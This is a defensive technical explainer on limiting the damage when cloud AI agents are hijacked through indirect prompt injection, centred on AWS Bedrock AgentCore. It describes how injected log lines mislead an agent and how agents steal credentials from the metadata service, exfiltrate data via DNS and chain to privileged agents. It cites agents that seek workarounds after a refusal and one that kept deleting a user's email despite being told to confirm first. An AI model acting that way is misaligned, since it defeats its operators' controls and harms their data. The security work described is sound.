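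An action has to be inside all of these limits. Let G be the actions that the role's own policies grant, B the boundary, S the session policy, O the organisation's limits and D the explicit denials. For a role that gets no grants from resource policies,

allowed = (G ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D.

Suppose the shop's agent starts a session to diagnose the payment service, and the organisation's policies permit all four of these actions:

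| Action | Granted to the role | Inside the boundary | Inside the session policy | Explicitly denied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment service's logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Restart the payment service | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Change a permission | Yes | No | No | No | Refused |
| Delete the logs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |

A permissions boundary is most useful against later mistakes. If an administrator attaches a far too broad policy to the role next year, the agent still can't use any permissions outside the boundary.

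If a resource's policy grants access directly to a role's session instead of to the role, the grant works within the same account even when the boundary and the session policy leave the action out. The organisation's limits still apply, and an explicit denial in any policy still overrides the grant. A team that never wants its agent to delete the customer database should therefore deny the deletion explicitly, not just omit it from the boundary.

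A boundary also limits only the identity it is attached to. The outsider got the shop's agent to broaden the payment service's permission, so a boundary on the agent's role would have helped only if it blocked such changes. A boundary on the payment service's role would have limited what the outsider gained even after the change, provided the agent couldn't remove that boundary too.

### Three roles for a fault-diagnosis agent

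Suppose the team now wants an agent that finds out why the checkout page is failing and recommends a repair. The easiest choice is a role that can read and change most things in the account, so that a missing permission doesn't stop an investigation in the middle of the night. An attacker who hijacks this agent can do almost anything the team can.

How much a read-only role limits the damage depends on what the role can read. AWS supplies a ready-made policy called ReadOnlyAccess. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess*, a page on a site that tracks AWS's ready-made policies, counts 3,061 actions in the version of 30 October 2026 and rates the policy high risk. The policy lets its holder read any file in AWS's S3 storage service and any table in its DynamoDB database service. The holder can also read stored configuration values, including encrypted ones if the encryption key's own policy allows it, and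 the settings of small on-demand programs, where developers often leave passwords. A read-only role can therefore lead to write access, because an attacker who finds a database password this way may be able to log in to the database and change it.

A better read-only role limits access to named resources. The diagnosis agent needs only the payment service's logs, performance measurements and current configuration, so its role excludes customer tables and stored secrets.

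Repairs can then go through a separate program with its own role. The agent can request one of a few listed repairs, and the program makes the change once it has the required approval. The agent's role allows it to submit requests but not to change production.

| Role | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| Broad | Change permissions, delete databases, copy customers' data, make private storage public, create resources at the shop's expense |
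| ReadOnlyAccess | Read stored files, tables and many secrets across the account, use those secrets elsewhere, mislead an engineer |
| Read-only, named resources | Read the payment service's logs, measurements and configuration, mislead an engineer |
| Named resources, with a separate path for changes | All of the previous row, plus request a listed repair at a harmful time or persuade an approver to accept it |

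Even the narrowest role exposes whatever the payment service writes to its logs, which may include customers' names, email addresses or login tokens. The team can keep most of that data out of the logs, but not by changing permissions.

The false diagnosis also remains under every role in the table. If an engineer believes it and broadens the permission by hand, the outsider gets the same result as before. The platform's check doesn't block the change because the engineer is allowed to make it.

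### Keeping credentials away from the agent

A narrow role limits what stolen keys can do. Other measures make the keys harder to steal or less useful to a thief.

AgentCorruption worked because the agent's tools could reach the metadata service. The flaws Mascellino reported in AgentCore's development kit exposed keys because customers had attached a role to the environment that runs the agent's code. In both cases, software that an outsider could influence had access to the keys.

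A safer design keeps the keys in a separate program, outside the environment where the model's code runs. The agent sends its requests to this program, which checks and signs them, then forwards them to the cloud platform. An attacker who controls the agent can still make requests but can't steal the keys, and the team can set the program to refuse some requests. A code interpreter that only does calculations on data the agent gives it needs no cloud role.

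Amazon Bedrock AgentCore can let an agent call outside services without giving it a private key. *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity*, an AWS post that the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE republished, describes how the agent requests an access token from a service called AgentCore Identity. That service has AWS's key management service sign the request to the company that issues the token, and the private key never leaves the key management service. A hijacked agent could still request a token and perhaps leak it, but the token expires, whereas a stolen private key would work until somebody replaced it.

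The team should also block any tool or interpreter that doesn't need the metadata service from reaching it. Where that isn't possible, the team has to assume that every tool that can reach the service has the execution role's full permissions. This is the case in an AgentCore virtual machine, where any code can obtain the role's keys.

Short credential lifetimes help less than they seem to. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that AWS's new identities for agents, previewed in December 2026, come with credentials in two formats. One lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts 12 hours by default, though administrators can cut that to one hour. A script can copy a lot of data in an hour, and an attacker who still controls the agent can have it fetch new keys. Expiry mainly helps after the team has regained control, because stolen keys then stop working without anyone having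 to find them. A policy that accepts the keys only from the shop's own network does more, because it makes them useless on the attacker's computer from the start.

Limits on outbound traffic help prevent the theft of data as well as keys. If the agent's environment can connect only to a short list of destinations, an injected instruction can't easily make the agent send data to an attacker's server or fetch new instructions from one. The list has to be strict, because an attacker can also open an account on an allowed site, such as a popular code-hosting service. The limits must also cover DNS, which Unit 42 used to get data out of AgentCore's code interpreter.

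The firewall usually has to allow traffic to the cloud API, and an attacker can use that API to send data out, so the team also needs an access policy. The policy can deny the agent's role any action that makes data public and any request to storage outside the company.

Putting public and internal agents in separate cloud accounts limits the damage if these other defenses fail. AgentCorruption reached every AgentCore agent in the same account and region. If the public chatbot had been alone in its account, the same keys would have exposed only the chatbot. Companies often need some traffic between accounts, and AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* explains how to specify who may call an agent, from which accounts and over which private network. Companies should keep these exceptions few because each one weakens the separation.

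### One identity per agent

When ten agents share a role, the role needs the permissions for all ten tasks, and an attacker who hijacks any one agent gets all of those permissions. If each agent has its own identity, the team can give it only the permissions its task needs.

AWS announced IAM for agents, a feature for limiting agents' access, at its re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026. AWS aims to give each agent its own identity, "with no more access than the person it's working for", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. The feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. Before issuing credentials, AWS compares the environment a program is running in with a template for its identity, according to 林. That should make it hard for one program to pose as another, but it can't detect when a legitimate agent is following an attacker's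 instructions.

KBY Technologies points out that an agent with a broad role can do everything the role allows, even if it has its own identity. Ten agents with separate identities but the same broad role are hardly safer than if they shared one identity, though the team can at least tell from the records which agent did what.

### Acting for a user

An agent that serves many people may be able to read everyone's data without knowing who is asking, so it could show an employee a file they aren't allowed to open. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends passing the user's authorisation along with each request, so that the infrastructure and the services holding the data enforce the limits and the agent's code doesn't have to.

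HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, another republished AWS post, describes how this works. The user logs in with an identity provider and consents to the agent accessing particular resources. The application exchanges a code from the login for an access token limited to what the user approved. AgentCore Identity keeps that token in a vault, tied to that user, and the process checks that the same person made the request and gave consent. Microsoft's identity platform has a similar mechanism, the on-behalf-of flow, in which a service exchanges a user's token for a new one that works with a second service.

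This prevents an employee from using the agent to get around their own restrictions. It protects much less against indirect injection, because the attacker's text arrives during a legitimate user's session and the agent can act on it with any permission that user has approved. If the on-call engineer can change production and lets the agent do so, the outsider can use that permission through the log line. Under the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, the agent's privileges would instead drop to those of the outsider who wrote the line. An agent started by an automatic alert has no user, so the team must choose its permissions some other way.

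Companies may also want an agent to have fewer permissions than the developer it works for. In a blog post on its managed MCP servers, AWS describes labels that IAM policies can check to distinguish an agent's API calls from the developer's own. A policy could let a developer delete a database but refuse the same request when it comes through one of those servers. But an agent on the developer's laptop may be able to bypass the servers by using the developer's ordinary command-line tools.

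*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to identify agents from the variables that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex set when they start a tool. A company's identity provider can use these variables to mark the credentials it issues as belonging to an agent, and the mark then appears in AWS's activity records. The method assumes that agents don't try to hide. That assumption is reasonable for record-keeping, but an attacker could inject an instruction to remove the variables, so a company shouldn't rely on them to block an attack.

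### Rules for individual tool calls

IAM can't check everything that matters about a request. In an example from AWS, it can't distinguish a firewall rule that opens remote login to the entire internet from a harmless one. A policy engine between the agent and its tools can make that distinction because it receives every argument in the tool call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes such an engine in detail. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the tool's arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. The engine applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

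Writing rules for every task by hand would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read emails and post messages. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. When the agent tries to do so, the engine blocks it because no rule allows sending email. The agent then posts the summary.

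The model that proposes changes can also fall for the injection. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, however persuasive the injected text is.

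Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Three kinds of adaptive attack, including an automated one, raised the success rate only slightly.

These headline results don't test the guarantee, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed change to represent a careless user. The rules could therefore expand whenever the model suggested it. The low rates show that GPT-4o was good at writing rules, even after it had read hostile text. The rate on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, and it was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed for the whole task.

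The reviewing workload also looks small, since only 6% of proposed changes would have added permissions. But Li and colleagues found that few of AgentDojo's tasks require an agent to change its plan. An agent investigating an outage changes its plan constantly and would probably ask for new permissions more often. Misleading log entries would prompt some of those requests, and the reviewer might have no better evidence than the agent.

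Progent is a research system, but AWS sells something similar. AgentCore's Policy feature checks tool calls at a gateway between agents and their tools. Its rules are written in Cedar, an open language from AWS for specifying who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. As in IAM, an action is denied unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The shop could permit its agent to restart only the payment service, and forbid any firewall rule that admits traffic from the whole internet. Customers can add their own small programs at the gateway for checks that are hard to express in Cedar.

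These rules cover only the calls that go through the gateway. If the agent also has a shell tool and an execution role that can change firewalls, it can call the cloud API directly, bypassing the Cedar rule. Shi and colleagues describe a similar gap in Progent, which can't check an agent product's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy. The execution role therefore has to be narrow as well, and the tool rules should further restrict what the agent can do.

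Other designs build on the same idea. In *Mapping the Agent Before Anyone Attacks It* (Stevens, 2026), the first control for an operations agent on Google Cloud is a policy check that refuses requests by default. *AI Agent Authorization Beyond Authentication* (McDaniel, September 2026) describes AWS's Dogwood, which makes authorisation stateful, so that a decision can depend on what happened earlier. That could catch a sequence of calls that each look harmless, such as reading a customer file and then opening a public ticket.

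AWS's Greenlight, announced alongside IAM for agents, turns rules written in ordinary language into rules that software enforces the same way every time. KBY Technologies notes that consistent enforcement doesn't ensure that the rules are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* makes the same criticism of Progent.

 

That paper, from March 2026, says that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update step to loosen the rules. The solver shows any loosening, but someone still has to reject the change.

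### What good rules still permit

Some attacks need no permission beyond what the task requires. If the shop's agent is allowed to restart the payment service, an outsider who keeps triggering restarts can keep the checkout page offline. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, and they removed two from AgentDojo in which the injected text steered a travel agent to a different, legitimate hotel. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks like these, and Progent barely reduced their success. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so it can't stop a false diagnosis.

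The permissions a task needs are also hard to predict. A team can use a session policy to limit each session to the service named in the alert, but the payment service may be failing because of a database that the alert doesn't mention. Either the agent has to stop and ask for more access, or the team has to grant it beforehand. Teams often run the agent in a test account for a few weeks and then grant only the permissions it used. This works well for routine jobs but badly for the rare outages this agent is meant to handle.

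The work also grows quickly with the number of agents and tools. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* (2026), also an AWS post, describes companies with hundreds of agents and thousands of tools. With 200 agents and 2,000 tools, there are 400,000 pairs of agent and tool to allow or refuse, even before considering the arguments to each call. Teams will write broad rules for whole groups of agents or keep the setup program's defaults. AgentCore's default role shows the risk of keeping the defaults, since AWS itself told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles have "a flat permission structure" at odds with least privilege.

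*AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, quotes an October 2026 post from AWS's public sector team. In the post, Brigette Bucke and Marc Cressall trace prompt injection, excessive agency and information disclosure to one condition, "uncontrolled delegation". A system delegates trust when it accepts input, action when it gives an agent tools, and access when it opens its data. They advise teams to ask what checks the boundary at each of these points, and they consider the delegation uncontrolled if the answer is "the model decides".

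The shop's execution role and tool rules check what the agent does and what data it can reach. Nothing comparable checks the outsider's log line when it enters the model's context, so whether the agent trusts it depends on the model. Bucke and Cressall suggest that teams plant a harmless instruction in their own documents, ask the agent an ordinary question and see whether it obeys the instruction. The test takes five minutes. Teams learn much more from a failure than from a pass, because an attacker can try many other wordings.

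Amazon Bedrock AgentCore offers tokens tied to a user's consent, so the criticism in the APIs.io article that Bedrock's public record shows no way for an agent to act under a delegated identity is too strong. The criticism is based on the APIs.io catalogue, which has no entry for AgentCore's API.

Delegation is hardest to control when agents call other agents. Suppose the shop splits its work between a diagnosis agent that can only read and a repair agent that can change production. Each role looks sensible by itself, but if the repair agent does whatever the diagnosis agent asks, an outsider who hijacks the diagnosis agent can also use the repair agent's permissions. The default role that Unit 42 examined allowed this across a whole account, because any agent could call any other, including one with higher privileges.

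To find out what a hijacked agent can do, a team therefore has to trace every chain of calls from that agent to others and add up the permissions along the way. The team can shorten those chains by listing which agents may call the repair agent. It can also restrict requests to the repair agent to a fixed list of repairs, because a free-text message would carry the outsider's words into the context of an agent that can change production.

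## Do human approval and monitoring catch what remains?

Human approval stops some of the harmful calls that an agent's permissions allow, but reviewers miss many of them, and they miss more as the number of approval requests grows. Monitoring can also stop some attacks, though it is less effective against those that look like normal work. It also helps a team find out afterwards what the agent did and why.

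### What the reviewer has to see

An approval step holds a tool call until a person accepts or refuses it. It is most valuable for changes that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database with no backup. Software outside the model has to enforce the pause. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

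Suppose the online shop's agent now has to ask for approval before it broadens the payment service's permission. The engineer on call needs to see the exact permission, the service that would get it, and the source of the recommendation, which is a log line containing a customer's input. The permission and the service look like part of an ordinary repair, so the source may be the only sign of an attack. The approval prompt should take these details from the software's own records, because a hijacked agent could describe its request misleadingly.

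Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

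Sometimes nothing in an approval request looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected note gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, using a permitted tool and an approved address. A reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the attached report to an earlier step.

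They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

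More information clearly helped. Spelling out the effect may have helped further, but the study was so small that chance could explain that last improvement. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Whether reviewers keep paying attention

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who approve agents' actions get worse with repetition. He compares them to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm but, after weeks of false ones, eventually misses a real emergency. Reviewers will do a good job at first, he says, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He prefers to hold the person who deployed an agent responsible for what it does, and to limit the agent with layered policies.

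AWS gives its customers somewhat different advice. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read freely but requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. It also warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". The disagreement is therefore mostly about routine changes, where Brandwine's argument is strongest.

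After a series of outages, Amazon also added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. There was no attacker, but the engineer made the kind of mistake that the shop's outsider hopes for.

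The largest set of measurements comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, but most of the requests are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A more revealing experiment, with 1,053 paid testers, replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

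Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people review them badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Still, the decline within sessions is what Brandwine's argument predicts.

The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did much better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even when they saw only a short description. The tasks were different, but half of the requests they reviewed were also unsafe, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. An engineer who encounters a real injection once a year is more like the testers.

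Long experience with agents may not make human approval more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. Vendors therefore shouldn't treat it as evidence that users trust the agent.

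### Saving approval for a few actions

If reviewers stop paying attention, the obvious remedy is to send them fewer requests. The shop could let its agent read logs and restart the payment service freely, and require an engineer's approval only for permission changes, deletions and anything that makes data public. Ordinary code should decide which calls need approval. AWS warns against leaving that decision to a model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because the text could cause it to misclassify a call as low-risk.

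Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions, though. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who approved every action separately let about 40% of the seven through. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 but let about 60% of the seven through, mostly by approving them when asked. The seven excessive actions came from the agent, not an attacker, and participants weren't protecting a production system.

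A classifier can do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943. Automatic review did worse in Yan's study, letting through about 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

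Approval also takes time. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions a day would take an engineer about 55 minutes, and ten would take less than six. Waiting for someone to look at a request can take much longer than deciding on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

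If the shop's engineer doesn't answer an approval request at night, AWS advises passing it to someone else or, failing that, blocking it. The checkout page might then stay broken until morning. That delay is probably acceptable if it avoids giving a stranger a broader permission, but not if it only holds up a restart that any engineer would have approved.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents tend to look for another way to reach the same goal. Brandwine has seen this even in agents that nobody had attacked. He gets better results by explaining why an action is forbidden, but a hijacked agent may have other text in its context that contradicts the explanation. The reviewer should therefore examine the whole session after refusing a request.

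### What the audit log leaves out

Cloud platforms keep audit logs of API calls. An entry typically records which identity made the call, when, on which resource, and whether the platform allowed it. Amazon gives each of its own agents a separate identity, so its logs can show that an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee. But AWS's audit log doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on that logging, so an agent could copy files without leaving an entry for each one.

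The shop's log would include the permission change but not the text that led to it, so an injected call and a genuine repair can produce identical entries.

A trace can supply the missing part because it records the steps of one run, including model and tool calls, as linked entries called spans. If the spans include prompts and tool results, an investigator can start from the permission change, find the tool call that caused it, and read what was in the model's context at the time.

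On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, much of the monitoring is off by default. AWS supplies only metrics, such as counts and timings, for agents, gateways and built-in tools. Memory stores also produce metrics, but customers have to enable their spans and logs. The Policy feature produces spans by default. Viewing spans or traces requires a one-time account setup of a feature called Transaction Search, according to AWS's *Get started with AgentCore Observability*. To get the full range of data, developers also have to add recording software to their own code, as AWS's *Getting started* explains. If a team does this only after an attack, it will have no trace of that attack.

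Traces may contain customers' data and passwords, so the team has to restrict who can read them. They also preserve the attacker's text, which could influence another agent that reads traces to diagnose faults.

Even a complete trace shows only that the model read the suspicious passage before it made the API call. To test whether the passage caused the call, an investigator can rerun the session in an isolated copy of the environment, with and without the passage. Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies.

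### Watching from beneath the agent

A monitor can also act while the agent is running. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built one called Argus, a different system from the ARGUS in the task-tampering tests. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open files or connect to a network. Argus therefore monitors what the agent's programs do, however the injected text was worded.

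Argus takes the user's request from a trusted input channel, and a model lists the files and internet hosts that the request names. The monitor then follows the agent and every program it starts. Reading files and working inside the task's own folder can go ahead immediately. Argus holds four kinds of operation until it has authorised them:

- sending data over the network;
- changing files outside the task's folder and other approved locations;
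- deleting or replacing files that existed before the session;
- sending signals, such as an order to stop, to programs that the agent didn't start.

The user's request or the operator's settings can authorise an operation directly. Otherwise, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the request. Argus also marks any program that reads a stored credential, and the mark moves with the data. A marked program can send data freely only to places that the user's request covers. When Argus rejects an operation, it stops the program responsible but lets the agent continue. After ten interventions, it ends the session.

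Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
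| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The paper's headline figure is an average defence success rate of 74.1%, but this includes attacks that the models refused on their own. About 45% of attacks failed without Argus, and Argus stopped roughly half of the rest. It did well against instructions planted in build logs, cutting their success rate from 100% to zero with GPT-5.1 and to 6.7% with Sonnet 4.6. It did much worse when the harmful operation resembled ordinary work, such as a web request. In six scenarios designed to probe its rules, Argus did not improve results for three of the four models.

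The measured overhead was small. Argus took 21.2 milliseconds to attach to an agent, and task completion fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Those figures don't include the wait while the second model checks a held operation, and that delay could matter for an agent that makes many network requests.

Calls to a cloud platform are harder for Argus to assess than changes to local files. On the agent's machine, restarting a service and changing its permissions can both appear as encrypted traffic to the same approved address. If a local program makes the call, the second model may be able to distinguish the two by looking at the command that started the program. But if the agent uses a remote tool, such as an MCP server run by another company, the cloud call happens on a machine that Argus can't monitor. Kashyap and colleagues tested only an agent that ran shell commands, and they say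 Argus's guarantees don't cover attacks that use only authorised operations. The shop would need to check the cloud calls at a gateway or on the platform.

### After a suspected injection

If the shop's team suspects an injection, it should first stop the agent, then save its traces, logs and memory before anyone cleans them up. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel any keys it has leaked. On AWS, an administrator can add a rule to the execution role that refuses requests made with keys issued before a chosen time. This also interrupts any other software using the role, so giving each agent its own role limits the disruption. The team must separately replace any passwords or API keys that the agent could read, because the rule doesn't affect them.

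Next, the team should review every change made under the role since the agent could first have read the planted text, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. New identities, new keys, broader permissions and public storage deserve the most attention because they can outlast the stolen credentials. The team also has to look beyond the agent's own role, because anything the attacker does with the payment service's broader permission will appear in the audit log under the payment service's name.

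A change may appear under an engineer's name if the engineer made it on the agent's advice. Approval records help to find such changes. AWS recommends logging who reviewed each request, when they reviewed it, and what they decided.

The team needs to check the agent's memory before running it again, because a poisoned entry could restart the attack. If the team can't tell which entries came from the affected session, it can restore a copy from before the planted text arrived, though this also erases any useful notes the agent has saved since. The team also has to remove the planted text from the logs and tickets that the agent reads, keeping a copy where no agent will find it. The outsider can still send another request to the shop, so the agent should stay read-only until the team has made sure that a customer's input can't lead to a permission change.

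## Who is expected to prevent it: the model maker, the cloud provider or the customer?

Most of the clean-up after an injection falls to the shop's team, which built neither the model that acted on the log entry nor the platform that ran the agent. Cloud companies divide these duties under a "shared responsibility model". In AWS's version, the provider handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" it. When a customer rents a virtual machine, AWS looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers' machines apart. The customer updates the operating system, configures the firewall and decides who may log in. AWS does more of this work in a managed service, but the customer still decides who gets which permissions.

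This division of responsibility can be hard on the customer. After the 2019 theft from Capital One, a US regulator fined the bank $80 million. AWS blamed the bank's configuration but soon released the safer version 2 of its metadata service. The dispute over AgentCorruption has gone much the same way. AWS has changed its defaults but maintains that nothing was broken.

### Why an agent blurs the line

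In ordinary cloud software, each party can check its own part. AWS can test whether one customer's machine can reach another's, and a customer can read its own code to see which requests the code will make.

An agent's safety depends on both the model and the role the shop attaches to it. The shop can't judge whether a role is safe enough without knowing how often outsiders fool the model. The model maker can't judge how much harm a fooled model would do, because it doesn't know what role the shop will attach. When an attack succeeds, the model maker can rightly blame the role, and the shop can rightly blame the model.

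Often more than three parties are involved. An agent on Amazon Bedrock might use a model from Anthropic, an open-source framework from AWS and an MCP server from a fourth company. One company can also fill several of these roles. Google makes the Gemini models, runs a cloud platform and sells Model Armor, a filter meant to catch injections.

AWS's advice to customers shows how their duties overlap with the model maker's. *AWS names uncontrolled delegation as the root flaw* quotes a post on "uncontrolled delegation" in which AWS's public sector team imagines a vendor hiding one sentence on page 47 of an 80-page bid, telling a procurement agent to recommend approval. The team advises customers to treat everything the agent retrieves as data and never as instructions. A customer can restrict what the agent does after reading the bid, but whether the model treats page 47 as data depends largely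 on how its maker trained it.

### A flaw or a setting?

According to Cornelißen, AWS had already narrowed the default role when its spokesperson told reporters that AgentCorruption was "expected and documented behavior". AWS began investigating Unit 42's report on the starter toolkit within a day, asked for more details in December 2025 and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026, but the only result was the warning against using the toolkit's roles in production.

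Neither finding seems to have a CVE number, the identifier used in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Dario Fadda (2026), writing on the Italian technology blog Spcnet.it the day after Zenity's disclosure, knew of none for AgentCorruption. Unit 42's article doesn't mention one for the toolkit's roles.

Other AgentCore problems do have CVE numbers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore harness, a managed service that runs the agent loop for customers. A logged-in user could send a request that already contained a tool call, and the harness could carry it out without going through the model. The user could reach only the tools the customer had set up. AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to do anything. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the Croatian national response team's copy of the record, scores the flaw 8.1 out of 10,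 with high potential harm to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability.

AWS issued a CVE for one flaw in the starter toolkit, but only a warning about the toolkit's excessively broad roles. *CVE-2026-4269* (2026) covers a missing check on who owned a storage location, which could let an outsider add code to an agent while the toolkit was building it.

| Finding in AgentCore | AWS's response | CVE number | What was left to customers |
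|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that skipped the model | Fixed its servers | CVE-2026-18830 | Nothing |
| Missing ownership check in the toolkit | Released a new version | CVE-2026-4269 | Upgrade |
| Package names that ran commands | Released new versions | CVE-2026-12530, CVE-2026-16796 | Upgrade |
| Broad roles created by the toolkit | Added a warning to its documentation | None reported | Write their own roles |
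| Sandbox that let data out through DNS | Updated its documentation | None reported | Move to a more isolated network mode |
| AgentCorruption | Changed the metadata default, later narrowed the role | None reported | Look for roles created before the change |

Severity doesn't explain the pattern. According to PointGuard AI's *Bedrock Agents Escaped the Sandbox and Shared Each Other’s Memories*, AWS scored the DNS problem 7.5 but declined to make a permanent fix. In each of the numbered flaws, software failed to enforce a rule it was supposed to, while the broad roles granted exactly the access their policies specified.

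The web request tool in Strands Agents, AWS's open-source framework, shows how fine this distinction can be. Zenity's researchers used the tool to fetch credentials from the metadata service, and AWS called the behaviour expected. AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026) concerns the same tool, which let operators tie a credential to a list of approved websites but also let the model choose a proxy, an intermediate server for the request. A model could put a credential at risk through a web request in both cases, but in the second, AWS had promised operators that the list would limit where the credential went.

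Vercel and Google had flaws like the one in the harness. Vercel, which hosts web applications, publishes an open-source tool that connects a coding agent in a sandbox to more powerful tools outside it. Untrusted code in the sandbox could use those tools to look up secrets or call cloud APIs without any decision by the model, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, lists a flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit that let attackers forge approvals for tool calls, with a score of 9.3. Aviatrix writes as if attackers had exploited all of these flaws and estimates a loss of $500,000, but its page lists no public exploit for any of them.

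All these records treat a tool call that skips the model as a security failure. If an outsider persuades the model to make the same call, the customer suffers the same harm, but a provider may say that the system worked as designed. This distinction is partly reasonable, because skipping the model bypasses all the instructions and filters the customer has attached to it, whereas persuasion works only some of the time. But it makes little difference to a customer whose model is as easily persuaded as Llama 3.3 was in Shah's log tests.

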